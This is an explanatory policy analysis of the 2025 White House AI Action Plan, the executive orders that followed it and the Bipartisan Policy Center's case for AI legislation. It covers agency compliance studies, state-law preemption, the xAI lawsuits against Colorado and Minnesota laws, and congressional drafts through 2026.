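In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the action plan should contain. Companies, universities and advocacy groups had until March 15 to respond, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported in its review of the comments. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, more than 10,000 responses arrived, and many of their recommendations appeared in the final plan.

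The White House published the plan on July 23, a day after the 180-day deadline for sending it to the president. It did not number the plan's actions, and analysts' counts differ. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* counts 103, while the Lexington Institute's *Five Things to Know from Today's White House AI Action Plan* counts 90. Most of the actions name an agency to lead the work but, unlike the assignments in Biden's 2023 order, set no deadline.

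The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, is mainly about removing obstacles. The White House planned to ask businesses which federal rules hold back AI and have agencies revise or repeal them. It also wanted to review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and consider states' AI rules when awarding some federal money. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework, which BPC had praised in 2023. This pillar also includes actions to support openly available models, retrain workers, protect people from deepfakes, and study how AI systems work and fail. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists many of these alongside the deregulation.

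The second pillar covers infrastructure, including faster permits for data centers and chip factories, a larger electricity grid, training for electricians and other tradespeople, and better defenses against cyberattacks. The third covers diplomacy and security. The White House wanted to sell American AI to allies, enforce export controls on advanced chips and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It gave the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation the job of evaluating advanced models for national security risks, some of the same work its predecessor had done under Biden.

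Trump signed three executive orders the same day to put parts of the plan into effect:

- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* directs agencies to speed up approval of large data centers and the power equipment they need. It also revoked Biden's data center order.
- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* told the Commerce Department to set up a program for companies that sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad.
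- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. OMB had 120 days to explain how.

The third order returned to Trump's January call for AI "free from ideological bias". A contributor to Brookings' *What to Make of the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* called the plan's provision on bias "remarkably heavy-handed" in a document mostly about removing regulations. Like M-25-22, the order relies on the government's power as a customer. It does not require companies to change the models they sell to the public, so its effect on other customers depends on whether companies build a separate version for the government.

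### What the plan needs from Congress

*The AI Action Plan* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes the plan as "an executive-led strategy with minimal reliance on Congress". This is accurate for much of the plan, since agencies can use their existing powers to revise their own guidance, lease federal land and test models. The Treasury Department can also clarify that existing tax law covers some employer-paid training in AI. American Action Forum supported the plan's direction but argued that the plan would have limited influence without legislation.

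The White House recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under relaxed rules, for areas such as medicine and finance. An agency can relax rules it wrote itself, but it can waive a requirement in a statute only if Congress has allowed it to. In September 2025, Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules. Mondaq's *Congressional Activity on AI Builds on White House's Action Plan* describes the bill as part of a broader framework for Congress, which also includes faster permits for AI infrastructure.

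Money is another constraint on the plan. The Lexington Institute noted that the White House did not call for large federal appropriations and expected private companies to make most of the investments. That works for data centers, which companies have commercial reasons to build, but less well for public research. Brookings pointed out that the plan relies on the National Science Foundation to expand researchers' access to computing power and data while the administration was trying to cut the foundation's budget. NIST also has a large role, and Congress sets the budgets of both agencies.

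### BPC's response to the plan

Early in 2025, BPC sent the White House recommendations titled *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*. It later examined the finished plan in a series called *From Vision to Action*. In its late-2025 article on AI governance, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Policy Center notes*, BPC mentions both and describes the plan as an outline of federal priorities. The article does not include the recommendations or the series' conclusions, so it does not show how many of BPC's requests the White House accepted.

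The AI Action Plan matches several positions BPC took publicly from 2020 to 2024, though these are not evidence of what BPC told the White House in 2025. BPC had asked for federal data that AI systems can easily use, and the White House recommended building high-quality scientific datasets. BPC had suggested lending employees who know AI to agencies that need them, and the plan includes a similar talent exchange. Both BPC and the White House favored voluntary standards from NIST and a shared research resource.

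BPC had also asked for things that only Congress could provide, including dedicated funding for AI and for NIST's work. It had argued that an executive order could achieve little on skilled immigration without a change in the law. The plan does not propose raising the visa caps or passing a federal data privacy law, which BPC had recommended since 2020.

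## What executive action can and cannot do without Congress

The Bipartisan Policy Center ended its post on the 2023 order with a short argument for legislation. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Executive orders direct federal agencies.
2. Later presidents can revise or revoke them, and Congress can nullify them.
3. Agencies leave many of the instructions undone. BPC put the share "verifiably implemented" at less than 40%.
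4. The 2023 order would not be enough to safeguard national security, ensure responsible use of AI by government and companies, or protect consumers' privacy, particularly that of children.
5. Lasting policy therefore needs carefully written legislation that both parties support.

The first four steps are reasons to want a statute, but not reasons why it needs support from both parties. The Bipartisan Policy Center gave that reason in its June 2023 comments to the Commerce Department, where it tied the durability of AI policy to bipartisan support. A law that one party passes alone is harder to undo than an order, but the other party may repeal it after winning control of Congress.

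### Where the 40% figure comes from

The 40% figure supports BPC's argument less than the post implies. It matches a finding in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023). The Stanford researchers split three earlier AI directives into 45 requirements and, in October and November 2022, searched public records for evidence that agencies had met each one. They found it for fewer than 40%. Two of the directives were Trump's executive orders of 2019 and 2020, but the third was a statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020.

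BPC presented the figure as a weakness of executive orders. In the study's breakdown, the statute did no better:

| Directive | Carried out | Could not be confirmed | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| All three | 27% | 58% | 16% |

(The study's own table has its first and last column headings the wrong way round. The figures here follow its text.)

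The act gave OMB until October 2021 to issue a memorandum on buying AI, reducing discriminatory effects and promoting innovation. It gave the Office of Personnel Management until July 2022 to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed. Both missed their deadlines. OMB issued its memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024, almost two and a half years late and only after Biden had ordered OMB to write it. His executive order seems to have been necessary to get the statute carried out.

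This doesn't mean that statutes work worse than orders. The act had only a handful of requirements, most with fixed dates, so the researchers could easily see when an agency missed one. Many of the orders' requirements had no deadline or public product, and agencies may have met some without any public record. Within the orders, agencies did better on requirements that named a specific product and a date.

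Lawrence and colleagues blamed the poor record on vague instructions and a lack of staff, expertise and committed leadership. The 2019 order, for example, required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI. The researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee which agencies this covered, but got no answer. They estimated that it covered 41. Five of these had published a plan, and the Energy Department's had the word "None" in every section.

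Agencies complied much better under Biden. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of 35 large agencies had published the compliance plans that M-24-10 required, or a statement that they did not use AI. The comparison with the 2019 order slightly favors Biden, since large agencies have more staff to write plans. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, also found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the 2023 order's management and hiring requirements that it checked. Both presidents used executive orders, so the improvement probably came from clearer instructions and more attention from the White House.

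Congress could still have helped with money. About 65% of agencies did not specifically request AI funding in their fiscal year 2025 budgets, according to Wang and colleagues, and a shortage of resources was among the most common obstacles agencies listed in their plans. BPC's warning that the 2023 order would take significant time and resources to implement is a better argument for involving Congress than the 40% figure.

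### Revocation and codification

BPC was right that a later president could revoke the 2023 order, but presidents often leave their predecessors' orders in place. Trump's AI orders of 2019 and 2020 were still binding on agencies in late 2022, nearly two years into Biden's term. They dealt mostly with research and the government's own use of AI, subjects on which the parties largely agreed. An order that both parties accept may last as long as many statutes. BPC's June 2023 comments fit this pattern better than its post does, because in them BPC attributed durability to bipartisan support rather than the type of document.

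A statute matters most when a new president wants to drop a policy. The clearest example is the requirement that agencies inventory their uses of AI. Trump created it in his 2020 order, and Congress then codified it in the defense act for fiscal year 2023, as Lawrence and colleagues note. When Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, agencies still had a legal duty to keep inventories, and no president could have ended that duty by order alone.

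The AI in Government Act also still required OMB to give agencies guidance. The two statutes help explain why M-25-21 kept so much of M-24-10, the memo it replaced, though the Trump administration also had its own uses for Chief AI Officers and governance boards.

The same act shows that a loosely written statute can require guidance without protecting much of its content. Congress told OMB to address discriminatory effects but left the details to OMB, so OMB was able to drop M-24-10's separate check for discrimination when it wrote M-25-21.

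### Companies, consumers and children

An obvious objection to BPC's claim that an order can't adequately protect consumers is that the executive branch already enforces many laws that apply to AI. BPC described some of them in its own June 2023 comments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had told AI developers to take "all reasonable precautions" before releasing products, and four agencies had jointly announced that their existing powers covered automated systems. Biden's reporting rule for the largest models also bound private companies.

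However, all of these powers come from statutes and cannot exceed them. A president can urge the FTC to pursue deceptive chatbots, but cannot give parents a new right to make a company delete their child's data. BPC noted in the comments that no federal AI law explicitly required developers or users to carry out impact assessments or audits. M-24-10 required impact assessments from agencies, but not from banks or landlords.

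Besides a privacy law, BPC wanted Congress to pass one or more AI governance laws that set broad requirements to protect civil rights. Agencies would then write detailed regulations, with stricter rules for riskier uses. BPC also warned that a privacy law should not stop developers from using the data they need to test for bias.

One argument against legislating is that AI changes faster than statutes do. A detailed law from 2022 might have needed amending by mid-2023. In 2022 the experts BPC consulted generally preferred to try a voluntary framework before considering binding rules, but by June 2023, BPC reported, the spread of generative AI had led experts in several fields to recommend legislation sooner.

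Broad laws with detailed regulations are a sensible answer to this, since agencies can revise a regulation without waiting for Congress. But such laws leave much of the work to the executive branch, which can be slow to do it, as OMB was with the guidance due in 2021.

### State law as the hard case

Congress can displace state laws with federal ones, a power called preemption. BPC discussed it in late 2025 in *Eight Considerations to Shape the Future of AI Governance*, part of which Longterm Wiki reproduces. The paper noted that most AI regulation in the United States was happening in the states, which had enacted hundreds of AI laws that year. Its first consideration is that "preemption debates will hinge on federal standards".

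BPC's evidence was a Senate vote. Cruz had tried to use the 2025 budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes the provision as a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation, which the Senate struck out 99–1 on July 1, 2025. According to BPC, many senators objected to the moratorium's length and to "preemption without replacement", meaning the removal of state rules without federal rules to replace them.

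Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium later took positions that fit BPC's explanation, though one vote can't establish their motives. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), an opinion article by a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, reports that Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Todd Young of Indiana and Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington have all backed national standards for AI since the vote. At least two of the three must have voted to remove the moratorium.

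In its June 2023 comments, BPC warned that a patchwork of state and city laws could confuse developers, slow innovation and make enforcement harder. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the 2025 article, BPC favored limited preemption, paired with federal standards on privacy, impact assessments, transparency and enforcement.

Trump tried to make progress without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces in full. A search found no BPC statement on it. Trump complained of "50 discordant" state standards and gave several agencies jobs to do. By June 22, 2026, as Jung reported, most had not done them:

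| Task | Deadline | Status on June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Done on January 9 |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published |
| Commerce Department: make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Not issued |
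| FTC: explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state rules on AI output | March 11, 2026 | Not issued |
| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |

The order would not have canceled any state law, even if every agency had met its deadline. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* explains that preemption comes from an act of Congress, or from a regulation that an agency issues under power Congress has clearly given it. An FTC policy statement would give the agency's view of the law, which courts could reject. The broadband money came from a program Congress had created, so Trump could withhold it only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". He also asked his advisers to draft legislation, and conceded in the order's opening section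 that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard.

The president could go to court, and in Colorado this had quick results. The state had passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI use that leads to unfair decisions about protected groups. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. By July the state had repealed the law, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

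Colorado is the best evidence against BPC's view, since a president who could not preempt the law helped get rid of it within months. It is less clear how much the December order contributed. Jung counts the case as the new task force's first win, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the Justice Department's announcement never mentioned the task force. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* says the department did cite the administration's AI policy in its complaint. The attorney general's agreement also makes it hard to know whether the law would have survived a full trial. Colorado lawmakers had been working on a narrower replacement, so companies there were not necessarily free of state rules.

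The Justice Department was less successful in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. In August 2026 it backed another xAI lawsuit (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a judge refused to block the ban while the case continued, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

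Lawsuits challenge one law at a time, while states pass hundreds a year. A court that strikes down a state law also does not replace it, and BPC said senators had objected in 2025 to removing state laws without a replacement.

### Back to Congress in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which contained the proposals Trump had asked for. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists seven areas in which the administration wanted federal legislation, including child protection, intellectual property, the workforce and the preemption of some state laws. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* contrasts the framework with the AI Action Plan because this time the White House explicitly asked Congress to act. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that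 developers needed certainty, "something that only Congress can provide", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026).

Kratsios made much the same point as BPC, although the administration focused more on limiting state laws and BPC focused more on what federal standards should contain. A search found no BPC statement on the framework.

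The administration also kept using executive action. In early June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion article in favor of federal legislation. Making participation voluntary was partly a choice, since Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require at least reports and test results. A voluntary accord with AI companies followed in September. Companies can leave such arrangements without breaking any law, so the arrangements depend on the continued goodwill of both the companies and the president.

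Several members of Congress drafted the kind of legislation BPC had called for. In March, Blackburn released a draft that would override conflicting state laws. Young and Cantwell proposed to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into statute and have it help agencies develop voluntary practices. This would prevent a future commerce secretary from closing the center. Jung expects their proposal also to displace state laws indirectly, by letting federal agencies take over the whole field, but voluntary practices look like a weak basis for that.

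In June, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most ambitious attempt, publishing a 269-page draft described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and impose new duties on the companies that build the most powerful ones. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people and businesses use AI. This combination of limited preemption and federal rules was close to what BPC had recommended.

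The draft had support from both parties, but the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The commission's co-chair Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounced any attempt to preempt the states. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and to resolve doubts in the states' favor.

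None of these bills, including Young's, had become law by early December 2026. In 2023, BPC had pointed to Young's work with Schumer and two other senators as a sign that the parties could cooperate on broad AI policy.
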